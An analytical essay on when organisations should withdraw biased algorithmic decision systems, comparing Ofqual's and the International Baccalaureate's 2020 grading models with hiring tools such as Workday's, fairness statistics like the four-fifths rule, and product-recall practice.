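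In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that banned it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. The company had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, so the order only prevented it from starting again. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban was due to end. The FTC can also undo such orders later, as it did in December 2025 when it set aside a 2024 order that had stopped the company Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews.

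States can take over some of this work. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's lending model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models for unfair lending. Like the complaint against Ofqual's model, this one concerned people being judged partly on the record of others at the same institution. But the alleged link with race gave Massachusetts a legal claim that a link with poverty alone would not have given it.

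### Who is responsible for Workday's software?

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court is considering whether a developer is liable for its customers' hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications through its platform. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, ruling on Mobley's allegations rather than on evidence, allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them.

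More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the Workday case (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

Workday is now trying to break up the group. In court papers of 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that the case combined three features, which two companies had built on different data and each customer had switched on and configured for itself. The plaintiffs also want to represent applicants by race, sex and disability, which Workday says could bring in millions of people at hundreds of employers. Mills reports that a hearing on splitting up the age claims is set for 9 March 2027.

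Workday's argument has some merit, because the same tool can produce different results at different employers, and an average across all employers could hide a disparity at one or wrongly suggest it at another. But accepting the argument would make the case much harder to bring. Someone who applied to 100 employers would have to challenge each one separately, and might have too few results from any one of them to show a pattern. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company has not had to withdraw it.

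### Who holds the evidence

Each of these systems of law requires someone to compare outcomes across many people, but the person complaining usually knows only their own. In the Workday case, according to Bot Mutiny, members of the age group must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence that it did. An applicant who received only a rejection email has no way to check whether the software even assessed them.

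| Who | What they usually hold | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its test results and sometimes the scores for many customers | Final decisions, and the race or disability of applicants |
| Deployer | Applications, final decisions and its own settings | The model's inner workings and results at other organisations |
| Claimant | Their own application and result | Everyone else's results |

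The deployer therefore tends to hold the outcome data a claimant needs, while the developer can better explain what caused the outcomes. A cloud service such as Workday may store both the scores and the hiring decisions, but its customers may control access to them. Courts can order companies to hand over data during a lawsuit, but a claimant usually needs to gather enough evidence to start one first. A British applicant can request their own personal data without suing, but not other applicants' data.

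EU law will help with some of this by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months and to tell people that a system is involved in decisions about them. The six-month minimum is short compared with the six years of applications in the Workday case.

The EU's 2026 amendments also let companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, under strict conditions. Deployers may do this but are not required to. The company must not share the data with other parties and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. These limits protect applicants' privacy, but they make it harder for an employer to help a developer trace a disparity, and the company may have deleted the data by the time someone sues.

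Responsibility can also move from one company to another. If an employer turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, EU law can treat the employer as the developer of a new high-risk system. The original developer must then share information about known failures and give the employer technical access. The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a statement would be legally required to correct the tool but might be unable to find out what was wrong with it.

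## Where does the Ofqual precedent hold for private companies, and where does it fail?

The Ofqual precedent holds best for a private organisation that uses its own system for one kind of decision and can stop without affecting anyone else. It fits poorly where one model serves thousands of unrelated purposes, because withdrawing the model to stop the harmful decisions would also disrupt its many other uses. The closest private comparison is the International Baccalaureate (IB), a private foundation that also graded students with a statistical model in summer 2020 and had to change their grades after protests.

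### The International Baccalaureate's 2020 grades

The IB is based in Switzerland and runs school programmes in more than 150 countries. Universities make conditional offers to students on its Diploma Programme much as they do to A level students. Diploma students get a grade from 1 to 7 in each subject. In March 2020 the IB cancelled that summer's written exams.

The International Baccalaureate's *Awarding May 2020 results further information* describes the substitute for exams, which combined three kinds of evidence. Examiners marked every student's coursework, instead of checking samples of teachers' marking as usual. Teachers predicted each student's grade. The IB then applied a "school context" factor, which was identical for all students taking a subject at the same level in the same school. It reflected how accurate the school's past predictions had been and whether its students had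 tended to do better or worse in exams than in coursework.

The IB's design was fairer than Ofqual's in one respect, because each student's own marked work counted. Its school factor also differed from Ofqual's use of past results, in that a school with a history of low grades would not necessarily lose out if its predictions had been accurate. But a student could still drop a grade because teachers had been too optimistic about earlier students. For schools with few students, the IB used data from other schools, according to a summary of Wired's reporting in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). Ofqual had instead relied on teachers for small classes.

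When the IB released results on 5 July, many students received grades well below their teachers' predictions, and some lost university offers or scholarships. Times Higher Education's *Controversy erupts over final International Baccalaureate results* quoted one student who felt "really cheated" after two years of hard work. Gulf News' *IB to make adjustments to results awarded for May 2020* reported that more than 24,000 students had signed a petition. The IB replied that the average total had risen from 29.62 points to 29.90, and that 55% of students get a different grade from their prediction in a normal year. Students could not learn from these averages, or from Ofqual's national figures, why their own grades had fallen.

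The IB opened a review service on 14 July, and about 700 of its 3,020 schools had requested a review by the deadline a month later. It issued revised grades on 17 August, the day of Ofqual's reversal. Schools could see them from 5 a.m. GMT, about ten hours before Taylor's announcement on the BBC, so the IB was not copying England. Scotland had reversed its own results six days earlier.

The International Baccalaureate's *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results* sets out the new rule. If a student's coursework grade was higher than the original grade, it replaced the original, as long as the teacher's prediction was no more than one grade below the coursework grade. Nobody's grade went down. The table gives the IB's three examples, and the last column applies England's rule, which takes the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

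| Teacher's prediction | Coursework grade | Original grade | IB's revised grade | Grade under England's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The IB never announced that it was scrapping its model, and students kept their original grades unless the new rule raised them. But the new rule left out the school factor, which had attracted much of the criticism, so the revision was closer to Ofqual's partial withdrawal than the word "adjustment" suggests. The main difference was that Ofqual fell back on teachers' estimates, while the IB used work that its examiners had marked, which gave it better protection against optimistic teachers.

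This also left more people dissatisfied. In December the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2020), acting for some of the students, complained that the new method effectively ignored teachers' predictions. This was nearly true because, under the new rule, a low prediction could block an increase but a high one could not raise a grade above the coursework grade.

### Norway's draft order

The most significant official action against the IB came from Norway's data protection authority. The authority first asked the IB to confirm that it complied with seven aspects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that Norway also applies, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*. In early August the authority gave notice that it intended to order the IB to redo the grades. It considered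 the grades inaccurate and the handling of students' data unfair, according to the announcement quoted in Privacy Kit's *we intend to order them to redo the awarding of grades* (2020).

O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* sets out the Norwegian data protection authority's reasons for its draft order against the IB. The grades depended partly on how other students had performed, the IB had not explained how it weighted the three components, and the school factor might not reflect a student's ability. The authority did not have to find that poorer or minority students had done worse. The GDPR covers both private and public organisations, so the draft order is a more useful example than Ofqual's reversal for someone challenging a company.

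The legal scholar Cyndecka, in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, also concluded that the IB had broken the law. The IB had insisted that it used an "awarding model", not a "computer-based algorithm". Cyndecka argued that if a formula calculates the result, using a teacher's prediction as an input does not make it a human decision. Cyndecka also wrote that Ofqual's model showed clear signs of bias. The equality analyses do not support a claim that strong, but the argument about the IB does not depend on it.

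The IB denied any breach and disputed Norway's right to investigate, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020). A company based outside the EU can face a separate regulator in every country where it affects people, while one based inside the EU deals mainly with a lead regulator. The IB argued that its relevant operations were in Cardiff. That would make Britain's ICO the lead regulator, because the UK applied EU data protection rules until the end of 2020. The ICO said it was in contact with both sides. Neither regulator appears to have ordered new grades.

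If Norway had confirmed the order, the effects could have been worldwide. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) pointed out that the IB could hardly regrade only its Norwegian students when it had processed everyone's data in the same way. (The blog's author also wrote for Mishcon de Reya, which later represented students.) A company that runs one model in many countries is exposed to the strictest regulator in any of them, but it can also spend months arguing about which regulator is in charge, which is longer than students waiting for a university place could wait.

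### Who can see the results

The IB's problem became visible even though the IB is a private organisation. Like Ofqual, it issued its results all at once, and students could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Those two conditions mattered more than whether a public body had issued the grades.

A rejected job or loan applicant, like someone refused a visa, usually gets the result alone and has no other score to compare it with. Someone who wants to hold a company to Ofqual's example would first have to discover that there was a pattern. A level students could do this in a morning because they got their results together and had their teachers' grades to compare them with.

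Evidence about how a model affects different groups is even harder to get. Ofqual could link grades to government records on poverty and ethnicity, and it published a 319-page report on its model. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) sets that report as material for an essay. The IB refused requests to publish its model and apparently released no breakdown of results by income or ethnicity, so outsiders had no good way to test whether the model had disadvantaged poorer students.

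Even Ofqual did not release everything willingly. It refused a request for statistics on the adjustments to A level grades. In its *Decision notice* (August 2021), the ICO accepted that an exemption for the effective conduct of public affairs applied, but ruled that the public interest favoured disclosure. Private companies don't have to answer such requests.

### Who the organisation answers to

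Ofqual answered to Parliament, and the education secretary could press it to change course. Governments had much less influence over the IB. After receiving letters from graduates and parents, the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research wrote to the IB to "kindly request information" about the grading. In Denmark, a member of parliament asked whether the government would get the IB to hand over its algorithm. In a reply published by the Danish parliament, the minister twice described the IB as a private international organisation. O'Hare and Amparbeng noted that no single politician was responsible for the IB and that students scattered around the world found it harder to protest together.

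The IB's public regulator in England was Ofqual. The IB had submitted its model to Ofqual before using it, according to Information Rights and Wrongs, and later cited Ofqual's approval in its defence. Within a week of the results, Ofqual was reportedly looking into the IB's grading. This was a weak outside check because Ofqual was about to issue grades from a model open to a similar objection. An AI company's safety testing can have the same problem if the outside tester shares the developer's assumptions.

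Ofqual's duty to promote public confidence allowed its board to withdraw the model without finding that it was biased. Companies have no such general duty, so a manager who wants to stop using a profitable system may have to show that it is faulty or that keeping it is a legal or commercial risk.

But the IB changed its grades without such a duty. Its announcement stressed that universities had to keep trusting its awards, and *International Baccalaureate announces change to awarded results* (Times Higher Education, 2020) quotes it as saying that the revised grades would be "an accurate and reliable reflection" of performance. Reputation can therefore have much the same effect as a statutory duty, but only with people whose trust the organisation needs. The IB needs the trust of schools and universities, whereas an employer with 200 applicants for each job can lose the confidence of those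 it rejects and still fill every post.

### Fallbacks, exit and money

Ofqual and the IB could act quickly because they already held a second judgement of each student. A company that automates a decision from the start may not have one. It can ask staff to take over, but they have to start from the original applications, some of which the company may already have deleted.

People's freedom to leave is often given as a reason to hold companies to a lower standard than governments, which is reasonable for chatbots but not for grades. A user who dislikes a chatbot's answers can try a competitor's, but an IB student could no more switch to another qualification in July 2020 than an A level student could. Job applicants are in a similar position, because the employer chooses the screening software. They can apply elsewhere, but another employer may use the same product. The employer can switch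 vendors, but may be satisfied with a tool that treats some applicants unfairly.

A company can have a commercial reason to withdraw a system when the people it harms are also customers. Schools pay to offer the IB's programmes, and hundreds of them complained. But the IB also had a reason not to inflate grades, because that would have made its diploma worth less to the next year's students. In hiring, an automated system saves the employer recruiters' time, while its mistakes harm rejected applicants. A scandal or a lawsuit can give the employer a reason to withdraw the system, but both usually require evidence that applicants don't have.

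### Three kinds of private system

These differences matter to different degrees depending on what the company does.

| Situation | Who can compare outcomes | Who can stop the decisions | Who else would lose the system | Fit with Ofqual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank scores loan applicants with its own model | The bank | The bank | Nobody | Good |
| A vendor supplies one scoring tool to many employers | The vendor, if employers share their decisions | Each employer for itself, or the vendor for everyone | Employers with no apparent problem | Partial |
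| A developer supplies a general-purpose model | Usually only the deployer | The deployer for its own use, or the developer for everyone | People using the model for other purposes | Good for the deployer's use, poor for the whole model |

The bank's position is closest to Ofqual's. It designed the model, holds the applications and results, and can go back to its previous way of assessing loans. It can also invite people it wrongly refused to apply again, although some will have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. The bank is able to withdraw the model, but it is less likely to do so because it has no minister or results day to force it to act.

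A vendor has an advantage over its customers because it can collect more data. Suppose an employer gets 30 applications from a minority group and the tool normally passes 30% of applicants. By chance alone, the pass rate for those 30 people could easily be from about 14% to 46%, so the employer could miss a serious disparity or see one that isn't there. A vendor that pooled results from 200 such employers would have 6,000 applications, and chance would usually move the rate by only about one percentage point. As Workday has argued in court, an average can hide differences between employers, so the vendor would also need to check each employer's results separately.

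Ofqual resembled a software vendor in that it designed a model for the exam boards to run, but it could also require every board to adopt the replacement rule. A vendor can switch off its tool, but it usually cannot make employers reconsider applicants they have rejected. For vendors, the precedent supports a duty to investigate problems across customers and warn them, and it supports withdrawing the tool if the tool itself is at fault. It gives less support to withdrawing the tool from every customer because of how one employer set it up.

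### A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model

In an invented example, a hotel chain builds a tool that sends each job application to a general-purpose language model, with instructions to score it out of 100. The chain interviews everyone who scores at least 70. It receives 4,000 applications, 1,000 of them from members of an ethnic minority, whose experience and qualifications are on average the same as everyone else's. The tool passes 900 of the other 3,000 applicants (30%) but only 210 from the minority (21%). At a 30% pass rate, 300 minority applicants would have got an interview, 90 more than did.

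A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The hotel chain can find the gap, but only if it has asked applicants about their ethnicity, enough of them have answered, and somebody compares the results. The developer is even less able to find it. It may have handled 50 million requests that day, and its privacy terms may prevent staff from reading them. Even if staff could read the requests, they would not see the applicants' recorded ethnicity, the pass mark of 70 or the list of interviews.

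Once the hotel has found the gap, it can start looking for the cause by rescoring the same applications with only the names changed. If the 1,000 scores rise, the model is probably reacting to names. If they stay the same, the cause may be the hotel's own instructions, such as to mark down qualifications from abroad. Withdrawing the model would not fix that, because the hotel would give the same instructions to the next one.

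| Action | Who can take it | Effect on the hotel's applicants | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the scores | The hotel chain | Recruiters read the applications | None |
| Cut off the hotel's access | The developer | The hotel must stop or find another model | None |
| Forbid the scoring of job applicants | The developer | The same | Other employers lose the service, including any with no disparity |
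| Retrain the model | The developer | The gap may shrink, after a delay | Answers on other subjects may change |
| Withdraw the model | The developer | The hotel must stop or find another model | All users lose it |

The hotel can act first and with the least disruption to others. If recruiters took five minutes over each application, reading all 4,000 would take about 333 hours, or nine weeks' work for one person. That is a lot of work, but it is small compared with the effect of withdrawing the model. A clinic might be using the model to summarise letters, a software team to find errors in code, and a blind person to describe photographs. These users have no connection with the hotel, yet each would have to find and test a substitute at short notice. The hotel, meanwhile, could switch to a competitor's model with an equal or larger gap, since the name-swapping studies of CVs found disparities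 in models from several companies.

If the gap also appears at other employers and under different instructions, the fault is probably in the model, and no single employer can correct it. The nearest equivalent of Ofqual's decision would then be for the developer to forbid the scoring of job applicants until it had fixed the problem. Ofqual's model had only one purpose, so ending the harmful use meant withdrawing the model. The developer of a general-purpose model can end one use without withdrawing the model, and the precedent supports ending the harmful use much more strongly than it supports withdrawal.

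### Reasons to hold companies to it more strictly

The Norwegian authority's draft and Cyndecka's analysis support the view that a private organisation should meet the same standard as Ofqual. A decision harms a person equally, whoever makes it, if it relies on other people's records, cannot be explained to that person and may be wrong about them. Cyndecka noted that breaches of the GDPR's basic principles can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. No final ruling tested the argument against the IB, so it remains a respectable but unsettled legal position.

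Ofqual withdrew its algorithm under pressure from students, MPs and the press, and on the basis of figures it had published. Companies seldom face all of these conditions, so they are less likely to correct a harmful system if they wait for complaints. Weak outside scrutiny therefore arguably gives companies a reason to commit in advance to withdrawing a harmful system, rather than justifying a lower standard. This argument is an inference from the comparison, and no court or regulator appears to have adopted it.

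Companies can also prepare the fallback that Ofqual happened to have. In the hotel example, recruiters could read a random 5% of applications without seeing the scores, which would mean 200 applications and about 17 hours of work. This would keep staff in practice and give the hotel human judgments to compare with the model's, though 200 applications would be too few to measure a small gap between groups. If a company says it cannot withdraw a system because nothing could replace it, it may have failed to plan for a replacement.

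### How the precedent can mislead

Companies that follow the Ofqual and IB cases could end up responding to public anger instead of harm. Both organisations changed their grades after large numbers of articulate students and schools complained. A hiring tool with a nine-point gap produces nothing as easy to share as a bad image from a chatbot. A company that judged its systems by public confidence, as Ofqual did, could leave that tool running for years while withdrawing harmless features that looked bad.

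The replacement may also be worse. In England, it left a wider gap at the top grades between independent schools and sixth form colleges than the algorithm had. At the hotel, recruiters might pass an even smaller share of minority applicants than the tool did, and if nobody had measured their decisions before, the change would look like an improvement. An employer can use this objection to defend a biased score only if it has measured the bias in its recruiters' decisions.

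The precedent also fits hiring poorly because jobs are scarce in a way that grades are not. Ofqual and the IB could raise some students' grades without lowering anyone else's, though universities had to deal with the extra successful applicants. A lender can approve more loans if it accepts more risk, but an employer with one vacancy cannot offer it to everyone who should have had an interview. To correct past decisions, the employer might have to take the job from the person who now has it, or compensate people who might not have been hired anyway. Companies can stop relying on a model, as Ofqual did, more easily than they can reverse its past decisions, but reissuing the results was what helped students most.

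## When should an unexplained disparity be enough to withdraw a system?

An unexplained disparity should usually be enough to stop a system from refusing people on its own while its operator investigates. It should be enough for full withdrawal only if the operator has a fallback that is likely to treat people better, and the case for withdrawal is strongest when refusals do lasting harm. Some people would withdraw any system until its operator can explain the disparity, and others would keep it running until somebody shows that it is biased. Both rules depend too much on whether the disparity has been explained and too little on what happens to applicants in the meantime.

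### Two tests of the same gap

In an invented example, a retailer uses a tool to decide which job applicants can take a half-day practical test. Over a year, the tool approves 9,600 of 16,000 applicants from one ethnic group (60%) and 2,160 of 4,000 from another (54%). Nobody at the retailer knows why the rates differ. At a 60% approval rate, 240 more people from the smaller group could have taken the test.

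The best-known check on a gap like this is the four-fifths rule, from hiring guidelines that the EEOC (1978) and other US agencies adopted. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The retailer's ratio is 54 divided by 60, or 0.90, so the tool passes.

A significance test asks how likely such a large gap would be if both groups really had the same chance of approval and only luck separated them. The overall approval rate is 58.8%. With groups of this size, luck would typically move the gap by about 0.87 percentage points, a figure known as the standard error:

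√(0.588 × 0.412 × (1/16,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 0.0087

The actual gap of 6 points is about 6.9 standard errors. Analysts usually consider a gap of more than about two standard errors unlikely to be due to chance, and a gap as large as this one would occur by chance far less than once in a billion times.

The tests give different results because the ratio doesn't depend on how many people applied. With 160 and 40 applicants and the same approval rates, the ratio would still be 0.90, but the gap would be only 0.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. A ratio can also fail the four-fifths rule when the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers about the rule, gives the example of an employer that selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, a ratio of 67%.

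The same document describes four-fifths as a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and recommends a significance test when an employer makes many selections. Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The retailer therefore can't treat 0.90 as proof that there is no adverse impact. Neither test can determine whether 240 lost opportunities are practically significant, so that remains a matter of judgement.

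The ratio also depends on whether the employer counts approvals or refusals. In another of the agencies' examples, a ban on applicants with an arrest record excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The approval rates are 90% and 96%, which easily pass the four-fifths rule, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be refused. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise fairness software that presents the ratio as if it were the legal test for discrimination. They point out that US courts give more weight to significance tests.

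Neither test shows whether the two groups were equally qualified or what caused the gap. With enough applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so Ofqual doubted that significance tests were useful on its large datasets.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged employers to take race into account. The OPM, which manages the federal workforce, then removed them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC asked the White House to review its proposal to rescind them. The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November, according to the National Law Review, but the agency had apparently not issued one by early December. An employer can still use both calculations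 to decide whether to investigate a gap.

### A gap without an explanation may not be bias

Suppose the retailer learns that 10,000 applicants in the larger group (62.5%) and 2,400 in the smaller group (60%) could have passed the practical test. It could estimate this by also testing a random sample of the people the tool refused. Even a tool that made no mistakes would have a gap of 2.5 points. The other 3.5 points come from the tool's mistakes, which include wrongly refusing 8% of qualified applicants in the larger group and 13% in the smaller.

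Even unequal error rates don't prove bias. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives an example, credited to Grant, of predicting whether thieves will reoffend. Professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs a 10% chance. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A system that predicts reoffending for every professional and no amateur applies the same rule to both groups, but among people who would not reoffend, it wrongly predicts reoffending for 53% in the first group and 1% in the second.

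The retailer's error rates could have a similar cause. If a larger share of the smaller group's qualified applicants are borderline cases, a tool that applies one standard to everyone will miss a larger share of them. But the error rates could be exactly the same if the tool marked applicants down for something irrelevant, such as an unfamiliar school.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that forcing error rates to be equal can itself cause harm. In its data from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose society is best served by detaining anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. To equalise the rates at which they wrongly detain people, courts would have to set a lower threshold for white defendants and a higher one for Black defendants. This would jail more low-risk white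 defendants and free more high-risk Black defendants. That could harm Black communities too, because most victims of violent crime know their attacker. Rearrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending because they also depend on where police look for crime. But a similar problem is likely for any two groups whose risks differ.

An analyst can try to adjust for relevant differences between applicants, but the data may omit some of them. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of loan officers who consider an applicant's payment history. If payment history differs between racial groups and the analyst has no record of it, the results can suggest discrimination where there is none.

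### A gap with an explanation may still be unfair

In 1955 the Duke Power Company, a US electricity firm, began to require a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded far more Black employees than white ones because fewer Black employees had diplomas. Although this explained the disparity, the Supreme Court found the rule unlawful in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) because a diploma had little to do with job performance.

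A statistical study that compared only employees with the same education would have missed much of the racial gap that the diploma rule caused. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias. Studies of the 2020 grades that compared students within a school have the same weakness.

Jung and colleagues showed how much the choice of controls can matter, using data on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. They estimated each person's risk of carrying a weapon and found that police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with similar risk. These disparities were substantially larger than those in an ordinary analysis that controlled for every variable in the data.

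A system can pass a standard accuracy check and still discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that scores applicants only by postal district, although it has other information about them. Black and white applicants with the same score default equally often, so the scores look fair. But if Black applicants tend to live in districts with high default rates, the bank refuses many who would have repaid. The bank can explain every refusal, but the practice is objectionable because it judges applicants by district alone.

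An operator must therefore find the cause, show that it is relevant to the decision, and show that no equally good method would do less harm. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should similarly choose the procedure with less adverse impact when two are about equally valid. If the retailer found that its tool marked down applicants for career breaks, which were more common in the smaller group, it would have explained the disparity. But if those applicants passed the practical test as often as anyone else, the explanation would be a reason to stop using the tool. Ofqual was in a similar position with independent schools. It could explain their advantage before results day but could not remove it.

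### Withdraw, keep or restrict

People who favour withdrawal until the operator can explain the gap argue that the operator holds most of the evidence and should bear the consequences of not understanding it. Otherwise, a company could benefit from not knowing the cause. There is some evidence for this concern in medicine. In an experiment reported in *The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018), 167 managers from a large medical device company were more likely to recall a product if they understood the root cause of the defect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require companies to find the root cause before a recall, according to Today's Medical Developments (2018). Shah said most of the managers were technically minded and wanted to know "why" before they took a costly step. A manager who cannot explain a disparity may hesitate to withdraw the system for the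 same reason.

One objection to this rule is that many large systems would fail it, because they affect so many people that small gaps are statistically significant, and the causes can take months to find. The rule would also encourage operators to offer the first plausible explanation, since any explanation would let them switch the system back on. Withdrawal can also be a mistake. Toyota recalled almost ten million vehicles between 2008 and 2010 over alleged unintended acceleration, and Ball and colleagues suggest that it may have acted unnecessarily under public pressure.

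An organisation that withdraws a system also has to deal with the effects that remain. *AI Debris* (2026), which proposes a procedure for shutting down AI systems, warns that biased decisions and dependence on the system can outlast it. If the retailer switched off its tool and deleted the scores, it would lose its best way to find the people it should invite back.

The main argument for keeping a system until somebody shows that it is biased is that a gap between groups can be weak evidence of bias. The system may also make fewer mistakes than people would, in which case withdrawing it early would harm applicants in every group. This rule also means that operators don't have to respond to every statistical difference or public complaint.

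But the delay harms refused applicants, who rarely have the data to prove anything. Product recalls suggest that companies can be slow to act when they make the decision. The University of Illinois reports that executives, not the FDA, decide whether and when to recall medical devices, and that delays are common. In 2010 the FDA sanctioned Johnson & Johnson for failing to recall faulty products promptly after numerous complaints. There is slight evidence of the same problem in AI. In *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI projects, some of the 28 practitioners who responded described a total of five systems that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but had continued to develop.

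Operators may also rely too much on others to catch mistakes. In the experiment by Ball and colleagues, managers were less likely to recall a device if a doctor could detect the defect before using it. That can be reasonable when the defect is a visible crack, but a recruiter who checks one application at a time can't see that a tool wrongly rejects 13% of one group and 8% of another.

As a compromise, the operator could restrict the system while investigating. The retailer could let the tool approve applicants but have a person review every refusal. Product safety rules offer some support for a graded response. FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* shows that the FDA considers how serious a hazard is, how likely it is to occur and who is at greatest risk, then assigns the recall to one of three classes.

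The main danger of restriction is that it never ends. An operator can promise an investigation, add a reviewer who approves whatever the tool recommends, and keep using the tool for years. A deadline for the investigation would help. The CPSC, the US regulator for consumer products, gives companies ten working days to investigate whether they must report a possible hazard, unless they can show that they reasonably need longer. After that, it presumes that they know whatever a diligent investigation would have found. CPSC's *When do I need to report a hazardous product?* also tells companies not to wait until they are certain before reporting.

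These rules require a prompt report, but a report does not automatically lead to a recall, so the rules support quick disclosure more than quick withdrawal. Ten days would also be too short for the retailer to arrange practical tests for a sample of refused applicants. But it could apply the same principle by setting a date after which it will stop using the tool unless the evidence supports keeping it.

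### Comparing the tool with its replacement

The retailer's obvious fallback is to have people read the applications, but whether this would help depends on the reviewers. The table shows how many qualified applicants the tool and two possible review teams would wrongly refuse.

| Who decides | Larger group (10,000 qualified) | Smaller group (2,400 qualified) | Total | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
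| The tool | 800 (8%) | 312 (13%) | 1,112 | 5 points |
| Team A | 1,200 (12%) | 456 (19%) | 1,656 | 7 points |
| Team B | 1,200 (12%) | 336 (14%) | 1,536 | 2 points |

Team A would make results worse for both groups and widen the gap. Team B is a harder case because it would look fairer, cutting the gap that first caused concern from 5 points to 2. But it would wrongly refuse more people than the tool does, 24 more from the disadvantaged group and 400 more from the other, larger group. The gap would narrow only because the larger group's results would get much worse.

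Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that many technical methods for making AI fairer do this, because they measure fairness only as the difference between groups. In cancer screening, for example, a system could satisfy this measure by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well, which would help nobody.

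Someone could still prefer Team B because they value equal treatment in itself. A rule that exposes one group to more mistakes can also be humiliating, even if it makes fewer mistakes in total. But in this example the change causes 424 more wrongful refusals, including some in the group it is meant to help. That is hard to defend unless the retailer can easily correct those refusals.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum standard for every group. The retailer might decide that no group should lose more than 10% of its qualified applicants. The tool would fail that standard for the smaller group, and both teams would fail it for both groups. The retailer would then have to improve one of them or combine them.

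It could combine them by keeping the tool's approvals and having people review its 8,240 refusals. At five minutes each, this would take about 687 hours a year. Reviewers could only overturn refusals, so wrongful refusals could not rise above 1,112. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, even Team A would leave only about 155 of these uncorrected. The real number would probably be higher, because reviewers may misjudge the same applications as the tool.

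Under this arrangement, reviewers would approve some people who would fail the practical test, in addition to the 472 the tool already approves. These mistakes are tolerable when the result is a wasted half-day, but they would be much more serious if the tool approved people to fly aircraft. The gap could also widen if reviewers corrected more mistakes in the larger group, although neither group would have more wrongful refusals than before.

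An organisation can make this comparison only if it has measured the fallback. The retailer could give both teams the same sample of applications and send everyone in the sample to the practical test, whatever the tool or the reviewers recommended. If it waits for a scandal, it will probably have to choose without these figures, as Ofqual's board largely did over one weekend.

### What should change the decision

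An operator can reasonably take more time when a wrongful refusal is easier to reverse. The retailer can invite people back as long as it still has vacancies. A lost university place or a missed rent payment is harder to put right, so the operator of a system that causes such losses should respond faster and on less evidence of a fault.

The number of decisions due during the investigation matters just as much. If the tool wrongly refused qualified people in the smaller group at the larger group's rate of 8%, it would refuse 192 of them a year instead of 312, a difference of 120. If applications arrive steadily, about 20 of these extra refusals would occur during a two-month investigation. The retailer could also have people review all the tool's refusals in those two months, which would take about 114 hours. But if all the decisions fell due on one day, the tool would make all 120 extra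 refusals before the investigation had properly begun. The retailer should then consider delaying the results, unless the delay would do serious harm.

Appeals reduce the urgency only if people use them and the appeals can correct the mistake. A refused applicant who doesn't know about the gap has little reason to appeal. If one in ten of the 1,112 wrongly refused applicants appealed and every appeal succeeded, about 1,000 mistakes would remain. The people with the least time or confidence might also be the least likely to appeal. Ofqual's staff gave this warning about the planned mock appeals. An automatic review of every refusal avoids this problem because the applicant doesn't have to ask for it.

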